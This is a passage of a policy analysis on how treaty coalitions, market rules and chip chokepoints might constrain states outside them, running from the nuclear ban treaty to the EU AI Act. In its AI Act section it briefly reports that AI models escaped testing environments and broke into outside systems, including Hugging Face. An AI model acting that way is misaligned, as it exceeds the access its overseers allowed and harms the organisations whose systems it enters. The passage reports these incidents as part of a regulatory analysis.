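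All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, which opened in New York in March 2017. So did nearly all the "umbrella states", allies that count on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. On the first day the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with representatives of about 20 other governments and asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. Norway had hosted the first humanitarian conference, but its government had since changed and it stayed away too. The only NATO member to take part was the Netherlands, whose parliament had insisted on it.

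On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which had led the lobbying, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty needed 50 ratifications and entered into force on 22 January 2021.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty may never develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They also may not host another country's weapons or help anyone do any of these things. This goes further than the NPT, whose members include several countries with American bombs on their soil. A nuclear-armed state could join the ban treaty first and then destroy its arsenal under an agreed plan. But the treaty leaves members to designate later the body that would verify the destruction,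 as Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes.

### The first review conference

The treaty now has 75 members and 26 further signatories, together more than half of all states, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). But growth has slowed, and only Ghana ratified in 2025. Tonga then became the 75th member, according to The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*.

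Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Unlike the last three NPT review conferences, it ended in agreement. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed the trust fund that would pay for it.

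In the declaration, members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They could agree on this fairly easily because every government that relies on nuclear deterrence was outside the treaty. Japan declined even to attend as an observer. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said it was essential to involve nuclear-armed countries, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*.

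Australia's attendance is less clear. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists it among the absent umbrella states. But the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *オーストラリアは下院副議長がオブザーバー参加*, reported just before the conference that Australia would send the deputy speaker of its lower house, its most senior observer so far.

### Did anyone behave differently?

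Members obey the treaty, but it requires little of them. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) checked the conduct of 197 states in 2025 against the treaty's prohibitions. It found conduct that conflicted with those prohibitions in 43 states, all of them non-members, and listed Iran and Saudi Arabia as causes for concern. The other 152 acted in line with the treaty, including about 50 that have neither signed nor ratified it. Because so many states comply without joining, membership probably explains little of the compliance.

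The nuclear-armed states have moved in the opposite direction. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell slightly during 2025, to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled retired ones. The number available for military use has risen every year since 2017, from 9,272 to 9,745. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all enlarged their arsenals in 2025, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February.

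The war in Ukraine and China's military expansion explain these increases much better than the ban does. But any stigma from the treaty has been too weak to stop the build-up. The treaty also fails the fourth test completely so far, because no nuclear-armed state has accepted it.

Some investors did respond. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN count the banks, insurers and funds with significant investments in 24 such companies. The number of these institutions fell from 287 in the report of early 2024 to 260 a year later, but the value of the shares and bonds they held rose from about $477 billion to $514 billion. Arms companies were popular with investors after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and there is little sign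 that being excluded by some funds left any of them short of money.

The treaty has had little success with umbrella states either, though they would be the easiest outsiders to influence because they have no warheads to give up. Norwegian People's Aid found that all 33 of them assisted or encouraged other countries' nuclear arms in 2025, for example by joining nuclear strike exercises. Many have increased their involvement since 2022. In the UN General Assembly, 44 states still oppose the treaty, and three-quarters of them are European.

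Australia has shifted the most. In 2018 Anthony Albanese, then in opposition, persuaded the Labor Party to promise to sign and ratify the treaty once in government. Since he became prime minister in 2022, Australia has sent observers to the treaty's meetings and abstained on the annual UN resolution rather than voting against it, but it has not signed. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands also sent observers to the first meeting of members, in 2022, though Germany had stopped sending them by 2025.

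Spain's parliament came close to backing accession to the treaty, which would have made Spain the first NATO member to join. Sumar, the junior party in the governing coalition, proposed a motion to advance accession, and shortly before the vote ICAN's *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW* predicted that the government would support it. But the Socialists abstained on 22 September 2026, and the motion failed. Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026) reports that the Socialists said they shared the goal of disarmament but wanted to act together with NATO allies.

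Sweden's case is similar. It voted for the treaty in 2017, but the American defence secretary then reportedly warned that signing it could damage military cooperation. Sweden never signed, and it joined NATO in 2024. Governments in this position have cared more about being protected by a nuclear-armed ally than about any embarrassment over relying on one.

Survey researchers have tested whether voters might push such governments to join. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for a study published in 2020. Among participants who were shown no arguments, 75% wanted Japan to join the treaty and about 18% did not. Others were randomly assigned to read official objections to the treaty or to learn that many people opposed it. Both messages reduced support, but a majority still favoured joining. In an American experiment published in 2022, the same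 researchers found that such messages also lowered support there, from a starting level of roughly two-thirds.

These experiments measured how well support for the treaty survives criticism. They did not test whether the treaty had changed anyone's opinion of nuclear weapons, and Japanese opposition to those weapons is much older than the treaty. The results suggest that public opinion is not what keeps Japan out of the treaty. Its government can ignore a large majority on this issue because few voters choose a candidate based on it.

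The best evidence that the treaty has influenced the great powers is what they have said. In October 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, saying that they had made a strategic error and should withdraw. It would hardly have done so if it thought the treaty was meaningless. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned "any and all nuclear threats", after Russia had made several over Ukraine. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners claim some credit for this wording, but India, China and the Western powers feared a Russian nuclear strike, which was enough reason to agree on it even without the treaty.

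### How long does stigma take?

Supporters say it is too early to judge. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) compares the treaty's membership with that of older treaties on weapons of mass destruction at the same age. The nuclear ban has fewer members than any of them did, but in recent years it has grown about as fast as the NPT and the ban on biological weapons once did. Great powers have also changed their minds after long delays. France and China joined the NPT in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The United States took 50 years to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons.

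These precedents are weaker than they look, because some of the most important states with the weapons joined each treaty early. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to the NPT from the day it took effect. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had all accepted the Geneva Protocol by 1930. Britain, France and Italy joined the landmine ban early and had mines to destroy. The holdouts could therefore see comparable countries managing without the weapon or living with the rule. No nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW, so its holdouts have no such example.

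The number of states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons has grown, since Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. But ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, has described the countries that maintain or endorse nuclear arsenals as a shrinking minority, according to The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*.

Critics mainly object that the treaty restrains only states that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. On the day of its adoption, the United States, Britain and France declared that it "cannot result in the elimination of a single nuclear weapon". Critics also say that any pressure it creates falls on democracies, where campaigners can organise. Members of a Dutch pension fund may complain about its investments, for example, but North Korea's missile programme faces no such pressure.

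The treaty's members did take on some new duties. They must help victims of nuclear tests, and they may not host an ally's nuclear weapons or rely on them for protection. But the treaty adds no legal barrier in Germany, Japan, Poland or South Korea, where one might soon matter, because none of them belongs to it. Debate about acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in all four countries in 2025 and early 2026, according to Norwegian People's Aid.

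Little evidence supports another common criticism, that the ban undermines the NPT. All the ban's members remain in the NPT, and the latest NPT review conference broke down over Iran, not the ban.

The evidence so far supports the critics' view of the treaty's effects, but the supporters may still be right about the long run. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years and may exist for many more, so a stigma that takes 50 years to develop could still be worth having. Stigma that develops so slowly would be much less useful against advanced AI, whose most dangerous versions might arrive within a decade.

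### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement was an attempt to avoid that problem by acting early. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated, already prohibited any country from claiming the Moon as its territory, but left open whether a country or company could mine minerals there and own them. Argentina proposed a treaty on the question in 1970, and a UN committee worked on it for most of the decade. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 5 December 1979.

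Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No country, organisation or person can own resources that are still in place. Members promise to create an international system to govern mining once it "is about to become feasible". One purpose of that system would be to share the benefits equitably among all members, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploring the Moon. The same rules apply to the other planets and asteroids of the solar system.

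This left the most contentious questions for later. Nobody knew who would decide that mining was about to become feasible, how large the developing countries' share would be, or whether a company could start work before the members had agreed. The drafters may have hoped that governments would accept a principle more easily before there was any money to divide. But a country that expected to reach the Moon first had good reason not to sign without knowing how much it would have to give up.

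American diplomats had helped write the agreement, but it soon met opposition in the United States. The L5 Society, a small group of space-settlement enthusiasts, hired a lobbyist and warned the Senate that the common-heritage rule would discourage private investment. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. France and India signed but have not ratified. The agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, and it took until July 1984 to get them.

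The Moon Agreement had 18 members at its largest, none of which has landed a spacecraft on the Moon. Saudi Arabia was the first to leave, notifying the UN in January 2023 and ceasing to be a member a year later. The notice gave no reason, but Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords six months earlier. The Accords are a rival set of principles that the United States launched with seven partners in October 2020.

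The Accords are not legally binding. They state that extracting space resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory, and they contain no provision on sharing the profits. Countries working on the Moon would announce "safety zones" around their operations to prevent others from interfering. By early 2026 about 60 countries had signed, including more than half of the Moon Agreement's remaining members, among them Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands. China and Russia have not signed and plan their own lunar base.

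The Accords succeeded partly because signing them brings a country closer to NASA's lunar programme, with a chance of contracts for its companies or a seat for one of its astronauts. Members of the Moon Agreement could offer only a share of future income from mining that none of them was able to do. In 2020 the Trump administration ordered the State Department to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law, which would bind countries that never joined. No one has mined the Moon commercially yet, so governments have not had to settle which view of ownership prevails.

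The Outer Space Treaty also set rules for things that did not exist yet, such as nuclear weapons in orbit, and every major space power belongs to it, so writing the Moon Agreement early was not the mistake. The difference is that the earlier treaty's restraints applied equally to two rivals who each feared what the other might do, while the Moon Agreement would have made countries with rockets share their earnings with countries without them.

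Negotiators faced the same dispute over mining the deep seabed, which a 1982 convention also called a common heritage. In 1994 they rewrote the convention's mining rules to suit industrial countries. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined, but the United States did not. States have made no similar attempt to revise the Moon Agreement.

### When the absence of great powers matters most

The landmine ban influenced some countries that never joined, but the nuclear ban and the Moon Agreement have had almost no such effect. Four factors help explain the difference: how much the holders value what the treaty restricts, how many holders there are, how visible any use is, and how much the holders depend on the treaty's members. The table compares five cases on each factor, with frontier AI as it stood in late 2026.

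| Case | Value to holders | Number of holders | Visibility of use | Dependence on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Low for most armies | Dozens; many joined | High | Some: American forces fight beside members |
| Cluster munitions | Moderate | Dozens; many joined | High | Some, for the same reason |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Nine; none joined | Unmistakable, but none used in war since 1945 | Low: the allies that matter stayed out |
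| Lunar resources | Unknown, possibly high | A few; none joined | High | Very low |
| Frontier AI | High | Two states and a few companies | Low for training, mixed for harm | Disputed |

Five cases are too few to show which difference matters most, especially since nearly all the differences favor the landmine ban. The cluster munitions case hints that military value matters most. Their use is as visible as landmine use, and members of both bans fight beside American forces. Yet the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and Lithuania left the treaty banning them, when they judged the weapon useful against Russia.

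When only a few states hold a weapon, a deal among them is easier to negotiate, as the two superpowers found with the NPT. But a treaty without them covers almost none of the weapons. If dozens of countries have a weapon, some of the less committed ones will probably join a ban, and those that remain outside begin to look unusual.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in value, judging by what American companies spend on it and how officials in Washington talk about their lead. People who expect superintelligence soon think AI could be worth more than any weapon, because it might decide who wins every later contest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, like electricity, and that talk of a decisive lead is mistaken. If they are right, a government would lose less by accepting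 limits than it now believes, but it will still act on that belief.

The holders' resistance also depends on the value of what the rule would take away. The nuclear ban requires its members to give up the whole weapon. A rule requiring outside testing would let an American or Chinese company keep its model and delay its release by some weeks, so resistance should be closer to what the landmine campaign met. A ban on superintelligence would meet resistance about as strong as the nuclear ban did, or stronger.

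Two states dominate the building of frontier models, fewer than have nuclear weapons, but it is disputed how long that will last. Because Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, a capability that two countries have today may be available in a hundred by next year. A treaty would then have more holders among its members, which would help stigmatize what it bans, but the rule would be much harder to enforce. The number of countries with the most advanced models, where the newest dangers appear, may stay small because training costs so much.

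The activity that worries safety advocates most is hard to observe. Landmines leave visible victims, and seismic stations around the world can detect a nuclear test, but a company can train a model and use it internally for months without outsiders knowing what it can do. Although its data centres are hard to hide, a building that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that serves a shopping website. Harm from AI is sometimes visible, as when a hacker shuts down a hospital, but investigators may not be able to tell which model helped. Smaller states would have to make some of this visible themselves, by imposing duties to report incidents and open models to testing.

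Opinions differ most on dependence. A pessimist would point to the American cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and to the many potential members of an AI treaty that also rely on the United States for defence, as Sweden and Spain did when they drew back from the nuclear ban. An optimist would reply that American companies need foreign customers and foreign-made chips. Because nobody was trying to sell nuclear weapons to the members of the nuclear ban, they have never had anything comparable to withhold.

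## Using markets, supply chains and finance to reach states that stay out

A coalition that wants rules on AI could withhold investment as well as chips and access to its markets. Some of these measures would also affect Chinese developers, who still rely on some of the same suppliers as American ones. But most potential members depend on the United States or China for far more than AI, so either country can retaliate.

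### Refusing to fund cluster munitions

The cluster munitions treaty of 2008 forbids its members to "assist" anyone in making the weapon. It does not mention investment, and members disagree about whether buying a producer's shares counts as assistance. Belgium outlawed such investment in 2007, and eleven members, including Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, now have explicit laws against it. The laws have gaps. For example, a Dutch fund that tracks a stock index may hold shares in a producer that makes up less than 5% of the index.

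Some large investors excluded producers of cluster munitions without a law requiring it. Norway's state investment fund began doing so in 2005 and dropped the American company Textron at the end of 2008. Textron made the CBU-105, a bomb with ten submunitions that each release four warheads to search for vehicles. The company said that very few failed to explode, but Human Rights Watch documented failures in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition had used the weapon. On 30 August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the CBU-105. Campaigners knew of no other American company still producing cluster munitions.

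Textron's own explanation, in a securities filing, was that sales depended on foreign buyers, that each sale needed approval from the administration and Congress, and that the political environment had made approval difficult. The American military had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007. Saudi Arabia had ordered 1,300 of the bombs in 2013, but the Obama administration suspended deliveries in May 2016. A month later the House of Representatives rejected a ban on such sales by only 216 votes to 204.

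Divestment therefore explains little of Textron's exit. The company kept making the bomb for more than seven years after Norway sold its shares, and stopped when it could no longer count on sales. Being excluded by investors probably made the decision easier, since a minor product was stopping some funds from investing in a company with annual revenue of over $13 billion. Campaigners had more effect through the evidence from Yemen than through divestment, because that evidence made officials and legislators reluctant to approve sales.

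Investor pressure seems to have mattered more to Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sells solar panels in Europe. In 2020 it moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, which continued production under new owners. PAX counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in cluster munitions producers in 2017, and 88 with $9 billion a year later, mostly because Textron and another American company had left the list of producers. Several of the remaining producers belonged to the Chinese state, which does not need investment from Dutch pension funds. American demand has since returned. In 2025, according to The Intercept, the Pentagon agreed to buy $210 million of new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned company.

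Frontier AI developers need much more outside capital than Textron did, so investors might have more influence over them. But a fund can only threaten to sell holdings it could do without, and the largest American technology companies are among the Norwegian fund's biggest holdings. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Norway later helped launch the September 2026 call on frontier AI.

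### Why a company might follow European rules everywhere

Refusing to buy a product puts more pressure on its maker than refusing to own its shares. The European Union has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and foreign companies that want to sell to them must follow EU rules. Some follow the same rules worldwide because maintaining two versions of a product would cost more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012.

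Whether an EU rule changes what a company sells elsewhere depends on how cheaply the company can separate its European business from the rest. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere, since making a second model would have been wasteful. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them in Europe in 2024 but used a software setting to keep American iPhones closed to them.

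European AI rules may or may not change how developers act in other markets. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker set elsewhere. On this view, AI rules could spread less, because a developer can sell the same model in every market and write the longer risk assessment only for Europe. The opposing argument is that the most important European safety measures apply to the model itself. If a developer has to test whether a model helps with biological weapons and then retrain it to refuse, it is unlikely to keep a more dangerous copy for customers in Brazil.

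The first argument is stronger for disclosure, and the second is stronger for testing and safety training. Under either argument, a developer could still sell a model at home first and bring it to Europe later, or never bring it at all.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises the Act's two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. None of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires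 developers to evaluate their models.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission may, through its AI Office, demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes.

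The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it has few staff for anything more ambitious. It was adding 38 as enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The first test of the EU's AI Act involved two American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin,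 2026) reported that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests under the Act dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies.

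The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 partly supports this view, since it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous work, which happens before a model has any customers. Smaller states could copy the Act and still fail the fourth test.

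### How much a fine would matter

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer that earns $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion annualised, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

The maximum fine could be much lower in practice, because it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the same developer had earned only $7 billion the year before, the Commission could fine it no more than $210 million. The faster a company grows, the smaller the maximum fine is relative to its current revenue. The Commission must also consider how serious the offence is and whether the fine is proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

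Suppose that a fifth of the developer's sales are in the EU. Leaving would cost it $13.6 billion a year, nearly seven times the $2 billion fine. If its next model would raise worldwide sales by 10%, and European testing delayed the release by six weeks, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion. On these invented but plausible figures, the developer should accept the delay and certainly should not leave. It might choose differently if it thought the delay would let a rival take a permanent lead.

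The possibility of losing the market therefore puts more pressure on a developer than the fine does. But shutting a developer out would cut off European companies and public services from tools they rely on, and they would complain to their own governments. Developers can also withhold products before regulators block them, as Apple did in 2024 when it delayed its new AI features in Europe and blamed an EU competition law.

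The American government treats many foreign rules on technology as attacks on its companies. Canada scrapped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December his trade office named European companies, including Spotify and Mistral, that it might restrict in retaliation.

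The EU has more to lose from such a dispute than it could collect in fines. It sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an additional 10% tariff on those goods would come to €53 billion a year if trade did not fall. German carmakers and Irish drug factories would suffer more than most, and the German and Irish governments would press the Commission to settle.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile for this reason. Technology rules spread abroad most easily when few politicians in Washington were paying attention, and many now are. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have already delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027,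 and to August 2028 for some products. The duties on general-purpose models remain in place, however, and the Commission has begun to use them against American companies.

More members would make the threat stronger. The combined economies of the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea are slightly larger than the American economy. If all of them required the same tests before a model went on sale, few developers could afford to give up so many customers, and Washington would have to spread its retaliation over more allies. But any of those allies could win a tariff exemption by being the first to drop the requirement.

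### Where other states hold the chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can halt the later stages. The supply chain for advanced chips has several. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI processors, but other companies make them. The chip factory coats a silicon disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. After many such steps, the factory or a partner joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data.

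The table uses rounded industry estimates for 2025, including figures from the research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint.

| Stage | Main holders | Approximate share | First effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | No new advanced production lines |
| Making chips for other companies | TSMC, Taiwan | 70% of revenue, and almost all leading AI chips | Most new AI chips stop within weeks |
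| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | 80% | Chip assembly slows as stocks run out |
| Machines that apply photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Japan | 90% | No new advanced production lines |
| Advanced photoresist | Several Japanese companies | 90% | Factories stop within months |

Chatham House calls ASML's position a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. But some cut-offs would take effect much faster than others. A Taiwanese ban on chip exports would affect American developers almost at once, while a Dutch ban on exporting new lithography machines might not reduce the supply of AI chips for two years or more, because factories take that long to install a machine and reach full production. Existing machines would keep running until they needed parts or ASML's engineers.

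Even then, chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose American companies own 100 units of compute and would normally have 200 a year from now. If all deliveries stopped tomorrow, they would still have 100 next year, less a few failures. A developer that needed 30 units to train a dangerous model could go ahead. It would also learn to do more with each unit, so its models would continue to improve. A cut-off would slow an AI race that depends on ever more compute, but it could not stop a project if the leaders already had the hardware for it.

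Japan has already used one of these chokepoints against another middle power. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third chip material to South Korea. Korean factories kept running by drawing on stocks, buying photoresist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium and helping local suppliers make purer hydrogen fluoride. When Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, they had not forced South Korea to give way, and Japanese exporters had lost business.

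### Why the holders would hesitate

None of these governments controls its chokepoint alone. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the US government could stop the company from building them. Brookings points out that American export rules already apply to some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Most EUV machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch ban aimed at American AI developers would first hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, whose governments the Dutch would want as partners.

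Taiwan has the most immediate leverage but the least freedom to use it. It relies on American weapons to defend itself against a Chinese invasion, and hopes for American help if one comes. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC gets about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America. Taiwan is not a member of the UN and most states do not recognise it, so it could not easily join a treaty. South Korea and Japan also rely on American protection, and host tens of thousands of American troops. The Netherlands belongs to NATO and wants American protection against Russia.

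Washington has other ways to respond, and Brookings expects that it would answer even a cautiously designed coalition by attaching conditions to sales of advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using security ties to discourage members. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In a draft letter that it may never have sent, the State Department wrote that signing is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers.

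A cut-off would affect China less because American pressure has already stopped much of the supply. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. A coalition could still withhold older lithography machines, servicing and Japanese chemicals, which Chinese factories use in large quantities. China has been preparing for that. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, and that the plan was to produce working chips in 2028, though 2030 was more likely. Each new restriction makes such projects more worthwhile to Beijing, so this leverage is likely to shrink.

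China can also retaliate quickly. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars, typically costing a few cents each. Within days China blocked exports from the plant in Guangdong that finishes most of these chips. Honda cut production in North America before the end of October, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control.

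Brookings concludes that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies as leverage, since this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The argument is persuasive for threats meant to force a new rule on the United States, but weaker when the United States has acted first. If Washington imposed tariffs to stop Europe from enforcing the AI Act, a joint reminder that the United States relies on their EUV machines and memory chips might limit escalation. Under at least one proposal, a coalition would go further and threaten the supply of chips to deter a race to superintelligence.

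### Losing access to American models

American control over frontier models is easier to use than control over lithography machines, because a company can switch off a model in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the 12 June order covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government knew of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

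The measure lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commerce Department revoked it on 30 June. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a "wake-up call" and described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. By mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

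Britain lost a different kind of access in September. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with the leading developers. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model, which only a set of American organisations could use.

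The White House reversed its request within about three weeks, as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain had something to offer, since its testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch. Most governments have no comparable testing institute and would have had less reason to expect an answer.

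Despite its legal powers, the EU has struggled to get access to some of the models that worry it most. When OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in 2026, officials were still pressing for access to Mythos, according to IAPP. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses to let it evaluate a model. But if the US government forbids the provider to share the model, the provider must break one government's rules or keep the model out of Europe. A model offered only to American customers is probably outside the Act, although Europeans could still suffer from a cyberattack planned with its help.

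Chinese models give other states a partial alternative. A government that has downloaded the weights of a strong Chinese model can run it on its own computers, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. Brookings expects these cheap models to remain important in many markets. But they may trail the best American models by months, and running them still requires chips, most of them designed in America. Security agencies may also object to using a Chinese model in a power grid or a hospital.

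Free models also weaken the coalition's market power. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may have few paying customers in Europe to lose. The Commission could fine it and order it to withdraw the model from the market, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

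## Building the means to check compliance: the test ban and AI evaluation

A coalition that restricts access to its market or its chip exports needs to know which developers are complying. Smaller states have dealt with a similar problem. In 1976, when a full ban on nuclear testing had little chance, Sweden brought seismologists together to design a network that could detect tests. That network now covers the world, although the treaty it serves has never taken effect. Governments have started comparable work on AI, but a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, produces no seismic signal that other countries can detect.

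### Sweden's group of seismologists

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In 1969 a Stockholm institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, which found that explosions of 10 kilotons (equivalent to 10,000 tonnes of TNT) or more were easy to detect worldwide, while those below one kiloton were hard to detect (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*).

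Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would lead nowhere and that a standing group with a fixed task was needed. Sweden formally proposed one on 22 April 1976, and the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) gives the terms. The experts would specify a global network of stations, the data each should send, and how data centres should analyse them. They would not judge whether the network was good enough to verify a ban, and taking part would not mean that a government accepted that it was. A government that opposed a test ban could therefore send its scientists without committing itself to anything.

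Britain supported the proposal but doubted that seismology could ever be enough. Its delegate argued that in some circumstances an explosion of 50 kilotons, more than three times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could go unidentified.

The Group of Scientific Experts first met that August, with a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian scientific secretary. The United States attended from the start, and Soviet experts had joined by the following summer. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one.

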